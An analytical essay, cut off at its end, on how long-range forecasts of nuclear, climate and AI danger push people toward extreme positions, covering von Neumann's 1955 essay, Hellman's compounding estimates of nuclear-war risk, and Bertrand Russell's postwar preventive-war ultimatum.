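# Long-range projections of technological danger: why they lead to extreme positions, and how societies have handled such dangers

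## The argument and where it comes from

A long-range projection of a danger extends present rates or trends to predict where the danger will stand decades from now. Scientists, officials and campaigners have made such projections about nuclear weapons, population growth, the ozone layer, the climate and artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers think these projections are themselves harmful, because a forecast that looks far enough ahead drives the people who believe it toward preventive war, world government, coercion, total bans or despair. These writers argue that humanity has survived its dangers by dealing with one problem at a time.

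The mathematician John von Neumann, in *Can We Survive Technology?*, made much of this case in Fortune magazine in June 1955. Later versions come from the American policy writer Oren Cass, in *How to Worry About Climate Change*, an essay of 2017, and from the political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. Pieced together from the three of them, the argument runs roughly like this:

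1. A long-range projection takes a danger that is small, slow or uncertain today and presents it as enormous a few decades on.
2. Limited measures look useless against a danger of that size, so people who believe the projection come to favour extreme positions.
3. Projections over such spans are usually wrong, because nobody can foresee the inventions and social changes that will intervene.
4. Societies that faced earlier dangers of this kind came through by handling problems singly, as they arose.
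5. Societies should therefore handle the present dangers in the same way, and distrust extreme positions that rest on long-range projections.

### What makes a position extreme

An extreme position is a proposal either to make very large, hard-to-reverse sacrifices now or to give up on acting at all. A position can be extreme in this sense and still be right. For example, jumping from the window of a burning house may be sensible.

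Drastic prevention is the familiar kind of extreme response, and includes worldwide prohibitions and wars that governments start to prevent later ones. Cass also gives examples from private life. The philosopher Travis Rieder suggested protecting our kids "by not having them", and the meteorologist Eric Holthaus responded to one climate report by announcing that he would never fly again and might get a vasectomy.

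The same forecasts lead some people to fatalism and inaction. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, then one of the most prominent scholars of international politics, declared that the world was moving toward a strategic nuclear war and added, in a remark that Mueller quotes, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." The New Atlantis' *After Climate Despair* describes some people in the climate debate who despair and others who deny that there is a problem or that any solution is possible.

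Long-range projections can also lead to reckless haste toward a promised rescue, which critics of alarm mention less often. A government might dim the sun with stratospheric dust because a warming forecast seemed to leave no time to study the side effects. It would be accepting huge, hard-to-reverse harm, as would a government that banned fossil fuels overnight. The same vision of the future can lead to both haste and prevention. *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode, traces how extreme enthusiasts for technology came to fear that superintelligent machines could threaten humanity.

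Whether a drastic measure is disproportionate depends on how bad the forecast outcome is, and people also dispute that. The climate scientist Michael Mann argued against Cass that one might objectively call the projected effects of unchecked warming catastrophic. Cass replied that physical science describes only the physical effects, and that calling the human consequences a catastrophe takes economic and social judgement. Cass has a point, but calling them "manageable" takes the same kind of judgement.

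### Three claims that need different evidence

The argument contains three separate claims, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others.

The causal claim is that long projections push people to extremes. Evidence for it would show people changing their views after they accept a projection, or holding more drastic views than similar people who never accepted it. Cass mostly offers examples of rhetoric that appears alongside forecasts. In the 2016 campaign the Democratic platform promised a climate mobilisation on a scale "not seen since World War II", and Senator Bernie Sanders called the American mobilisation of 1941 the right model. These examples suggest a link, but the causation may run the other way, with people who already want a sweeping programme using a forecast to justify it. Cass suspects this of some climate activists, and cites a group in Washington state that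 opposed a carbon tax in 2016 partly because the revenue would not go to the community investments it wanted.

Figures in the same essay are evidence against a strong form of the claim. Cass cites an Associated Press report that put 17% of Americans in the "alarmed" group that wants action now and 10% in the group that dismisses the science. Another 28% were concerned but saw the threat as somewhat distant, and 27% were on the fence. So after decades of climate projections, more than half of the public was somewhere in the middle, and even being alarmed is not the same as holding an extreme position. The causal claim might still hold for the smaller number of people who take a projection completely seriously, and they may matter more to policy than the rest.

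The historical claim is that societies got through by handling problems one at a time. Mueller has a good collection of failed prophecies that bear on this claim. After the First World War, many people, including a British prime minister, expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. The diplomat Joseph Grew thought a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". Instead, the Cold War ended with almost no fighting, and the Soviet occupation of eastern Europe and the division of Germany ended with it. These cases show that confident forecasts of doom can fail. (The interwar forecast failed only in part, since the next war came and was worse than the last, although the armies hardly used gas.) But the cases don't show why the worst did not happen, and the historical claim depends on that. Possible explanations include step-by-step handling, deterrence and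 luck. The philosophy blogger nescio13 (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, remarks that it "would be nice" if governance explained the fading of nuclear dread, and claims not to know whether the threat of mutual destruction prevented a war.

The practical claim is that societies should handle new dangers the same way. This doesn't follow from the history alone, because a method that worked on past dangers carries over only to dangers that resemble them in the ways that matter. Cass's essay describes a class of "worrying problems" that are forecast but not yet present, are irreversible once under way, and affect the whole of society. Its examples include climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and hostile AI. Cass concludes that such problems call for research, preparation and adaptation, and that too much worry leads to "paralysis, distraction, and overreaction". But step-by-step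 handling could fail on a problem that shows itself clearly only after it is too late to correct course. Cass answers that climate change, at least, moves slowly enough to leave time for adjustment, but this would have to be established separately for each of the other dangers.

The premise that long projections are usually wrong also raises a difficulty. Its best-known illustration comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan*. A Stone Age thinker who could predict the wheel would already know what a wheel looks like, and so would be well on the way to building one. Häggström (2026) quotes the example fondly in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, but rejects a philosopher's use of similar reasoning to dismiss the prospect of machines smarter than humans. By that reasoning, one could have dismissed every invention just before someone made it.

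The assurance that people will cope is also a long-range projection, so unpredictability is no reason for calm. Cass relies on an economic model in which the world is more than six times as rich in 2100 as in 2015, with or without climate change. The journalist Ryan Cooper, quoted in Cass's *Adding Economic Catastrophism to Climate Catastrophism Does Not Help*, objected that economic projections stand on "much shakier epistemological grounds" than climatic ones. Cooper did not expect growth to stop, which softens his objection. Still, anyone who distrusts forecasts of ruin because they extend to 2100 ought to distrust this economic forecast for the same reason.

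### Von Neumann's essay

Fortune published John von Neumann's "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955) in a series called "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980". Other contributors included the politician Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg (2025) recounts in *The Prophet of the Atomic Age* that the tone of the series was optimistic except in von Neumann's article. Von Neumann sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission and had designed a computer that helped to build the hydrogen bomb. Fortune's introduction to his article called his temperament "constructive pessimism".

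Von Neumann argued that technology was running out of room to expand. Since the eighteenth century, industry had brought cheaper energy, better control and faster communication. He thought people had mostly used these advances to run larger operations in the same time, rather than to finish sooner, because human reaction times and habits fix how long things take. The political and economic units that those operations affected grew to match. As long as there was more territory to expand into, this growth absorbed the tensions that technology created. By 1955 the units were approaching the size of the earth, so growth would soon be unable to absorb those tensions.

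On this account, the problem appeared first in war. By 1940, even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to serve as military units, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. With nuclear weapons, a minor invention might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. Existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in a war fought with the weapons of 1900.

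Von Neumann saw the bomb as one case of a wider problem, and spent much of the essay on useful technologies. He expected nuclear reactors to improve until, "a few decades hence", energy might be as free as air. Automatic machines, some already running with 10,000 vacuum tubes and making only a few errors a day or week, would move into factories and planning offices. His most striking example was deliberate control of the climate. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that dust from the Krakatoa eruption of 1883 could have cooled it by six degrees had it stayed aloft for fifteen years instead of three. People could melt ice fields by spreading a thin layer of dark material on them, for about what the railways had cost to build. But measures in the Arctic might change the weather of temperate countries, and the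 knowledge needed to improve the climate would also make climatic warfare possible. He argued that the danger lay in the power these techniques gave people, and that the more useful a technique was, the more it could unsettle the world.

Von Neumann therefore rejected bans. He argued that the parts of science are so entangled that, in the long run, suppressing the harmful ones would require ending all technological progress. Governments had tried to keep military secrets separate from open science, and the separation lasted perhaps five years. A ban would also have to last and cover the whole world, because anyone who broke it would gain an advantage. An authority able to enforce such a ban would have to be so powerful and perfect that its existence would mean the world had already solved its international problems. Finally, prohibition ran against the spirit of the industrial age, and von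 Neumann thought people would accept it only after the disasters it was supposed to prevent.

The point about enforcement still seems strong. The point about entanglement is weaker than it looks, because it depends on defining success as a permanent separation of harmful from useful knowledge. A restriction that holds for five years and then fails may be worth having if people use that time well, and a series of such restrictions would look a lot like the policy von Neumann ended up recommending.

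Von Neumann thought abolishing war would be better than banning technology, but he noted that the revulsion against war after 1918 had lasted less than twenty years and that fear of destruction had failed to restrain people before. That left day-to-day or year-to-year measures, "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". (Karl Popper and Charles Lindblom developed theories of this approach in the same period.) Von Neumann offered no recipe and thought it unreasonable to ask for one. He ended the essay by saying that people would need "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

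This is an argument by elimination, so even if it works, it shows only that small steps are the best option left, not that they are good enough. It also depends heavily on the word "correct", since von Neumann never says how many incorrect decisions the sequence could include and still succeed. The essay's only positive reason for hope is that the human species "seems to have a congenital ability to come through", after varying amounts of trouble.

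Von Neumann's own forecasts did badly, with the large exception of automation, where he was right about the direction. Energy was nowhere near free in 1980, during the second oil crisis. Von Neumann had expected coal and oil to be saved for the chemical industry, but people still mostly burned them. The transmutation of elements did not become the main trend of technology. Nobody controlled the climate, and in 2017 Cass still wrote that climate engineering offered no "guarantee or even likelihood of success". Von Neumann had said "a few decades" and often "may" or "probably", so 1980 was not a strict deadline for all of this, but seventy years later these forecasts still have not come true. He declined to guess whether the crisis would lead to war before 1980, which was the most important question.

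These failures strengthen the essay's case against grand schemes. Von Neumann warned that most first guesses about the social effects of new technology are wrong, and if the technical guesses are wrong too, there is even more reason to avoid grand schemes built on them. But the failures weaken his claim that things would go from "awful" to "more awful", because it relied on climate control, which was never developed, though the nuclear part of his diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

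Von Neumann's essay also fits the causal claim poorly, and never makes it. He looked twenty-five years ahead, saw a crisis beyond all earlier patterns, and recommended patience. He even wrote that people must think about the problems of later decades, in case success with the immediate ones proves futile. A long projection therefore need not lead to an extreme position, at least in print, though he reportedly favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union.

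### The objection from survival

Cass and Mueller both applied the argument to AI in September 2026. Cass seems to have done so with some unease, judging by the opening of *How to Worry About AI* (2026). Cass writes that humans typically "muddle through", but that a habit of explaining away every predicted cataclysm would serve people poorly if one were really imminent.

The objection behind that unease applies to the whole historical claim. Humanity's survival so far proves little, because if some earlier danger had destroyed humanity, nobody would be here to write its history. Any record that people can examine will be a record of survival, whatever the odds were, a distortion called survivor bias. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the base rate of human extinction (how often it has happened so far) is zero. It recommends starting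 any estimate from that figure, but grants that it is "only mild comfort".

Mueller jokes that people who now give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade will be free, if everyone is still here in ten years, to say that they were 90 percent right. The joke is fair, and so is the reasoning it mocks. Suppose someone thinks a danger is equally likely to carry a 10 percent risk per decade or no risk at all. A safe decade has a 90 percent chance under the first hypothesis and is certain under the second, so after one safe decade the probability of the first should fall from 50 percent to about 47 percent. Seven safe decades, roughly the time since von Neumann wrote, would lower it to about 32 percent if the risk stayed constant. Survival is therefore weak evidence against the danger, and someone who gives full weight to survivor bias would lower the probability even less.

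The objection does not affect the causal claim, since people may well take extreme positions on real dangers. But the historical claim needs more support than civilisation's survival. Near misses, events that could have led to catastrophe but did not, offer a better test because they leave evidence that survivors can count and examine. The history of nuclear weapons includes enough of them to test the objection later in this report.

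## How a small yearly risk becomes near certainty over a century

A small yearly risk adds up to a very large total risk when a projection covers enough decades, even if the yearly risk never changes.

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p of happening in any given year, if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through two is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance that the catastrophe happens at some point within n years is

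1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century safely is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63%. The table gives the results for other yearly risks. Its last column shows the chance, at each risk, of getting through 81 years safely, which is the time since anyone last used a nuclear weapon in war, in 1945.

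| Yearly risk | Catastrophe within 10 years | Catastrophe within 100 years | Chance of 81 safe years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 44% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 19% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 2% |

### Small disagreements become large ones

Eighty-one years without a catastrophe are only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1% as they are if it is 1%, so someone with other reasons to believe the higher figure could reasonably go on believing it. Yet over a century, the lower figure gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and the higher one gives 63%. Two people whose estimates the evidence barely distinguishes therefore end up disagreeing about whether a catastrophe is likely.

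The record is stronger evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, because 81 safe years would then be very unlikely, though survivor bias weakens this inference too. But a new technology has no such record. Even at 5% a year, there is about a 60% chance that the first ten years would pass safely.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped to invent public-key cryptography, has worked on the risk of nuclear war since the 1980s. In *An existential discussion*, a pair of articles by Hellman and Cerf (2021), he concedes that nobody can determine whether the yearly risk of a full-scale nuclear war is 1% or 2%. Over a century, a yearly risk of 1% compounds to a 63% chance of such a war, and a yearly risk of 2% to an 87% chance. He also contrasts the views of two former US defence secretaries. James Schlesinger thought that the country would need a strong nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity",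 while Robert McNamara thought that human fallibility combined with nuclear weapons "will destroy nations". A difference of one percentage point in the yearly risk could account for even so sharp a disagreement.

### Why only ending the risk seems to count

At any constant yearly risk above zero, the chance of catastrophe approaches 100% as the years go on. In his 1985 article *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*, Hellman compared the world's position to repeated games of Russian roulette. A revolver with more chambers lets the player live longer on average, but anyone who keeps playing will eventually die. He concluded that a third world war was "a mathematical certainty" on the current path, that a lower-risk strategy would not save anyone in the long run, and that the only escape was to move beyond war altogether. In *Nuclear War*, another essay from the 1980s, he applied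 the same reasoning to arms control. He argued that freezing the arsenals would help but "would not change the inevitability", and neither would halving them.

Compounding can push people toward extreme positions by making partial measures look useless. Suppose a treaty cuts a yearly risk of 5% to 2.5%. The chance of catastrophe within a century falls only from 99% to 92%, so the treaty hardly seems worth negotiating. But the chance within ten years falls from 40% to 22%, and the expected wait for the catastrophe doubles from 20 years to 40. The treaty looks useless only because the century figure is calculated as if nobody would do anything more to reduce the risk in the other ninety years.

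Hellman's reasoning also counts against his own remedy. He treated a world beyond war as a state that humanity could never leave. But if there were even a tiny constant chance of leaving it, war would still be certain in the long run. He saw this problem with disarmament, since people will always know how to build new weapons, but did not raise it for the abolition of war. No real policy can reduce that chance to zero, so requiring zero doesn't help anyone choose between policies.

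Some people draw a different lesson from the same premise. *Artificial intelligence as exit strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an accident will happen sooner or later if the risk of nuclear war does not fall, and proposes AI as a way out. Vinton Cerf, Hellman's co-author, considers "any positive risk of a global nuclear exchange" unacceptable, but asks only for measures to reduce it.

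### Snow and Morgenthau

The British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow made the best-known forecast of this kind in his 1960 address *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. Snow claimed to know "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. He predicted that without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within ten.

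Snow was right that China would soon have the bomb, which it first tested in 1964, but no nuclear weapon went off in war or by accident in the ten years he allowed. His forecast was conditional, and the outcome did not fully test it, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop all tests except those underground. However, those three countries continued the arms race, and France and China kept testing in the atmosphere.

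Snow's reasoning was weak in any case. Even if some bombs were bound to go off eventually, it would not follow that they would go off by 1970. To be 95% sure of an explosion within ten years, he needed to assume a yearly risk of about 26%, and he gave no grounds for a number near that.

His proposal was quite modest. He wanted a test ban as a first step, "just as a token", toward restricting nuclear arms, and he admitted that it carried risks. But his argument could justify much more. He described the choice as one between a risk and a certainty of disaster, and said that a sane man would not hesitate. If disaster really is certain, almost any gamble that might avert it looks reasonable, including a preventive war.

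On 10 November 1979, eight months before he died, Hans Morgenthau privately told his former student Francis Boyle that a nuclear war was coming and could not be prevented. Boyle recorded the forecast in an essay titled *2011* on the news site Scoop. Morgenthau thought the international system was too unstable to last for long. He told Boyle that SALT II, the arms treaty the superpowers had signed that June, was important for the present, but "over the long haul it cannot stop the momentum". He did not expect to live to see the war, but was afraid that Boyle might.

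Mueller is right that the forecast has aged badly, but its failure is weaker evidence about the yearly risk. Over the forty-seven years since the conversation, the world had a 62% chance of avoiding nuclear war if the yearly risk was 1%, and a 9% chance if it was 5%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence against the view that war was coming soon, but only weak evidence against a yearly risk of 1%.

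### Hellman's estimates of the yearly risk

Unlike Snow and Morgenthau, Hellman later put numbers on the risk and explained where they came from. Blackman (2009) described his 2008 estimate for a general audience in *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think*. Hellman started with a 6% yearly chance of an incident that could start a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. He multiplied this by a 33% chance that the incident does start one, and by a 10% to 50% chance that someone then uses a nuclear weapon. This gives a 0.2% to 1% chance each year that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon.

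Hellman estimated the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at 0.02% to 0.5% a year. He called this a lower bound because it covered only one way deterrence could fail. If the yearly risk stays constant, the risk over a century is 2% to 39%.

He later preferred a simpler method. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) tries to rule out figures that are clearly too high or too low. A yearly risk of 10% is too high, because it would have given the world less than one chance in 500 of getting through sixty years without a nuclear war. A yearly risk of 0.1% seems too low to him, because it would mean that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war. That leaves roughly 1%, by which he means 0.3% to 3%. Over a century, this amounts to a 26% to 95% risk of nuclear war.

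The upper limit follows from the record, but the lower limit is mostly judgement. Hellman notes that most of the roughly 1,000 people he has informally asked agree with both limits, which shows only that his intuition is common. Hellman (2022) gives a better argument in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He assumes one such crisis about every sixty years, and puts the risk that each would become a full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%.

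But a 10% risk every sixty years comes to only about 0.17% a year. To reach 1% a year from such crises alone, each would have to carry a 60% risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. With one such crisis every sixty years, even odds come to about 0.8% a year, or 57% over a century, while Bundy's odds come to less than 0.02% a year, or less than 2% over a century. Hellman points out that the American participants did not know about some of the Soviet nuclear weapons around Cuba, which is a good reason to distrust Bundy's low figure. Hellman also counts smaller crises and other near misses, so his 1% could still be right. But it is a judgement about the order of magnitude, and compounding it over a century makes it look more precise than it is.

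### What happens if the risk falls

All these century figures assume that the yearly risk stays constant. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, defends this assumption on the grounds that nobody can tell when the dangerous periods will come. He recognizes that past risk was very uneven, and thinks the worst month of the Cuban Missile Crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years from 1955. Unevenness alone changes the century figure little as long as the average stays about the same, but a lasting decline in the yearly risk would lower it a great deal.

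Catastrophe is not certain if the yearly risk falls quickly enough, contrary to Hellman's 1985 claim that it was certain even if the probability varied over time. Suppose the yearly risk is 2% in the first decade, 1% in the second, 0.5% in the third, and keeps halving every decade. The chance of getting through the first decade is 82%, through the second 90%, and through the third 95%. These chances approach 100% so quickly that the chance of getting through every decade is about 67%, which leaves about a one in three chance of catastrophe over all time. If the risk had stayed at 2%, the chance of catastrophe would have been 87% in the first century alone.

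As long as no single year's risk is 100%, catastrophe is eventually certain only if the yearly risks add up without limit. In this example they add up to 40%. Even when catastrophe is eventually certain, that may not matter to anyone. If the risk were 2% in the first year, half that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum would grow without limit, but so slowly that the chance of catastrophe in the first million years would be about 25%.

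Limited measures can therefore be useful. One halving of the yearly risk doesn't end the danger, but a long enough series of halvings can keep the total chance well below certainty. Hellman has since come close to this view. In 2020 he suggested that the highest acceptable yearly risk might decrease over time, because a level that would be unacceptable for a century might be acceptable for a decade.

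### What happens if nobody knows the risk

Uncertainty about the yearly risk also affects the risk over a century. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The chance of catastrophe within a century is about 10% in the first case and 99% in the second, so their overall estimate should be the average of the two, about 54%. Applying the formula to the average yearly risk, 2.55%, gives 92%, which is too high because it treats the risk as 2.55% when this person thinks it is either 0.1% or 5%.

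The shortcut is wrong because it ignores what people would learn from each safe year. After 81 safe years, the probability that the 5% hypothesis is true would have dropped from 50% to less than 2%.

Someone with no idea of the yearly risk of nuclear war might start by treating every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After 81 years without nuclear war, the weight on each possible risk p is proportional to (1 − p)⁸¹. The average of p under these weights is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

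This is close to Hellman's 1%, but the agreement is weak evidence because a uniform prior starts from a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year, which is far too high. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1/164, about half as much. A constant yearly risk of 1/83 would give a 70% chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years, but the uniform prior gives 55% when uncertainty about the yearly risk is included.

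### Why the risk might not fall

These corrections remove the certainty, but a chance of 54% or 55% is still terrible. The lower figure of one in three assumes that the yearly risk halves every decade, falling from 2% to about one in 50,000 after a century, and nothing guarantees that decline. If the halving stopped after three decades, leaving the risk at 0.25% a year, the chance of catastrophe in the first century would be 41%, and the total chance would keep rising after that.

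Risks can also go up. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Hellman thought the world was in effect playing one round of Russian roulette about every fifteen years. Later that year he raised his estimate to one round for each year the war continued, or a risk of about 17% a year. That may well be too high, but even at that rate, the chance of getting through three years safely would be 58%.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012), the astronomer Martin Rees warned that new superpowers could confront each other later this century in a standoff "handled less well or less luckily" than the Cuban missile crisis. Toton, who studies deterrence as a complex system, argues that the risk of deterrence failing is more uncertain than ever because nuclear weapons have spread to states with very different technical abilities.

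New technologies can also add risks of their own. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives at the start of every decade with a yearly risk of 0.5%, and people manage each one well enough to halve its risk every ten years. Each technology alone has only about a 10% chance of ever causing a catastrophe. But some of the older risk remains when new technologies arrive, so the combined risk climbs toward 1% a year and stays there. The chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 59%, nearly what a constant 1% yearly risk would give, even though people manage each technology fairly well.

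## How high stakes and a closing window make drastic action look reasonable

If a possible disaster is bad enough, even a small chance of it can seem to justify doing something terrible to prevent it. The reasoning uses expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose an action would kill 100 million people but would certainly prevent a catastrophe that might otherwise kill all 8 billion people alive. If the probability of the catastrophe is 1.25%, the expected number of deaths is 100 million whether or not the action is taken. At any higher probability, someone who simply minimises expected deaths will choose to kill the 100 million. Small yearly risks add up, so a risk of about one in 8,000 per year is enough to reach this threshold over a century.

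The threshold is far lower if the calculation includes people who don't exist yet. If Earth has a population of a billion for the next billion years, and each person lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ of them. If their lives count as part of the loss, the action breaks even at a probability of one in 100 million. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) notes that recent defences of longtermism, the view that people should choose mainly by the effects on the very distant future, all appeal to numbers on this scale. Many people deny that failing to create someone is a loss comparable to a death, and for them the threshold stays near 1.25%.

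Both thresholds assume that the action is certain to work and adds no risk. If it only lowers the probability of catastrophe, the reduction has to exceed the threshold, so cutting a 10% risk to 9% would not be worth 100 million lives if 8 billion are at stake. The assumption of no added risk is a serious problem for the threshold of one in 100 million, because a war that killed 100 million people could easily raise the chance of extinction by more than one in 100 million.

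### Why act now?

A large expected loss is a reason to act at some point, but people who can wait may learn that they don't need to act at all. Suppose the catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, so that doing nothing would lead to 400 million expected deaths, and that acting would cause 100 million deaths. Suppose also that ten years of research would settle whether the danger is real, and that the action would still work then. People who waited would have to act only if the danger turned out to be real, so waiting would lead to 5 million expected deaths, a twentieth as many as acting now.

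A closing window removes the option of waiting for an answer. If the action will be impossible in ten years, waiting is the same as doing nothing, and killing 100 million people now looks better than risking everyone. The argument for acting now therefore also depends on a fairly confident forecast that the window will close. In this example, waiting is still better unless the window has more than about a 24% chance of closing before the answer arrives.

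### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War, reasoned in much this way after 1945. He was writing *The Atomic Bomb* (1945), his first article on the subject, when he learned that a second bomb had been dropped, this time on Nagasaki. In the article, he called the outlook for the human race "sombre beyond all precedent" and already argued for forcing the world to accept a single government.

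The technical part of Russell's projection was accurate. In November 1945 he told the House of Lords that atomic bombs would become cheaper and more destructive, that a fusion bomb would follow, and that the Soviet Union would have its own atomic bomb within a few years. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, points out that all of this came true, although General Leslie Groves had predicted no Soviet bomb before 1965, if ever. The political part of the projection was that rival states with nuclear weapons would sooner or later use them on each other, and that only a world government with a monopoly of major weapons could prevent this.

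Lackey reconstructs the argument that followed as utilitarian. A small war in which only one side had atomic bombs would be less bad than a much larger war later in which both did, so if those were the only alternatives, the small war was the right choice. That choice was available only while the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs, which would end when the Soviet Union built its first.

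Russell preferred threatening the Soviet Union to fighting it. In October 1945 he proposed a confederation of nations that the Soviet Union would have to join, and wrote that if it refused after time to think, grounds for war "would not be difficult to find". In December 1947 he put the plan to the Royal Empire Society in London. The writer Harold Nicolson, who was there, reports in *Marginal Comment* (Nicolson, 1947) that Russell defended discussing world government by saying "I should rather like the human race to survive." Russell ruled out universal consent, because the great powers would veto it, and called compulsion undesirable, because it would mean a third world war. He wanted the good nations to unite instead. But he then said that they should tell the bad nations to join or face force, which shocked some of the liberals in the audience. Nicolson left wondering who would decide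 which nations were good.

Threatening a war seems to risk far fewer lives than starting one, provided the other side will probably give in. If the chance of refusal is 20%, an ultimatum backed by a war that would kill 100 million people has an expected death toll of 20 million, and the break-even probability falls from 1.25% to 0.25%. In January 1948 Russell called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would yield, and added that if it did not, a war in the next year or two might be short enough "not to involve utter ruin".

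By May he had changed his mind about the odds, and he wrote to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He expected such a war to leave western Europe lost to civilisation for centuries, but wrote, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worthwhile." His main reason for thinking the policy acceptable had been the chance that the threat would work. He still supported the policy after he stopped believing it would, which suggests that his support depended mostly on the stakes and the deadline.

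Russell was also wrong to expect a quick victory over the Soviet Union. According to Lackey, the United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and no more than fifty in 1948. In a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one American bomber completed its mission as planned. Lackey thinks that a preventive war would have massacred Russian civilians and left the Red Army in control of continental western Europe. The size of the stockpile was a closely kept secret, and Russell could have recognized that he had no way of knowing it. When someone at a talk in November 1948 asked why he expected a quick victory, he replied that "some people who knew" had told him.

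His list of alternatives was also too short. At the same talk, given at Westminster School, he said that if Russian policy did not change, the West could fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb, fight afterwards, or submit. In an article earlier that year, he had ranked a stable division of the world between the two sides as the best outcome, but he considered it unlikely. He thought a Russian return to capitalism was even less likely. The two sides coexisted for four decades, and then Soviet communism collapsed.

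### The same projection after the window closed

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and both superpowers had tested fusion devices by 1953. Russell no longer thought that anyone could win a nuclear war, but he still expected one if the rivalry continued. In his 1959 book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* he compared the superpowers to two drivers speeding toward each other, each waiting for the other to swerve. He argued that they might get away with it a few times, but sooner or later neither would swerve.

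He now proposed that Britain give up its nuclear weapons whether or not anyone else did. He also wanted an end to nuclear tests and a demilitarised zone in central Europe. By the late 1950s he considered submission to the Soviet Union preferable to war, though at Westminster School he had dismissed submission as unthinkable. He did not recommend it, and hoped that a disarmament movement would make the choice unnecessary.

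The projection that nuclear-armed rivals would eventually fight led Russell first to favor threatening war and later to prefer surrender to it. These positions may be consistent, since Russell said that his policy had changed "as circumstances have changed", and the expected harm from a war had risen enormously. But the projection did not determine the policy. British disarmament was also a much milder proposal than the ultimatum, because the United States would have kept its weapons.

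Lackey's main criticism of the 1959 book is that Russell again failed to consider an alternative. Both sides might build forces able to survive a first strike, which would make striking first pointless. The first nuclear submarines that would make such forces possible were under construction that year.

### What Russell advocated, and what he denied

Scholars still disagree about whether to call Russell's early policy preventive war, a war started now to avoid a worse one expected later. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes an unconditional call for war from a call for war unless the Soviet Union accepts international control. He divides the conditional version by whether its advocate expects the threat to succeed. He finds that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly advocated the conditional version and expected success. Only the letter to Marseille combined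 the threat with an expectation of failure, and Russell never publicly called for an unconditional attack. In a private letter of September 1945, he wrote that an American war on Russia within two years was the one thing that could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, thinks even Perkins concedes too much. Blitz compares Russell to a police officer who threatens a suspect with a capital charge to get a confession, as opposed to a prosecutor who asks a court for the death penalty. On this view, Russell used a conditional threat to prevent war. Lackey replies to this kind of defence that the difference between a conditional and an unconditional call for war "virtually dissolves" when an ultimatum demands that a state give up its sovereignty.

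Perkins seems to have the stronger argument. The condition Russell attached to his threat matters morally, because a state can avoid war by complying. But Russell said in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called", so his policy included starting a war if the threat failed. Blitz is right that Russell wanted peace, though many advocates of preventive war could say the same.

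Russell gave conflicting accounts of what he had advocated. After the Westminster talk he accurately denied having urged immediate war. In 1951 he admitted that he had once hoped threats would make the Russians accept the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Two years later he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the 1948 letter in 1954, and in 1959 Russell told a BBC interviewer that it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war. He then said he had completely forgotten the policy when he denied it. Perkins finds this hard to believe, given the 1951 admission, and suspects that Russell wanted to draw attention away from the harshness of the letter because he was by then a leader of the peace movement. Blitz blames confusion after years of hostile questions.

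### Preventive war and world government in America

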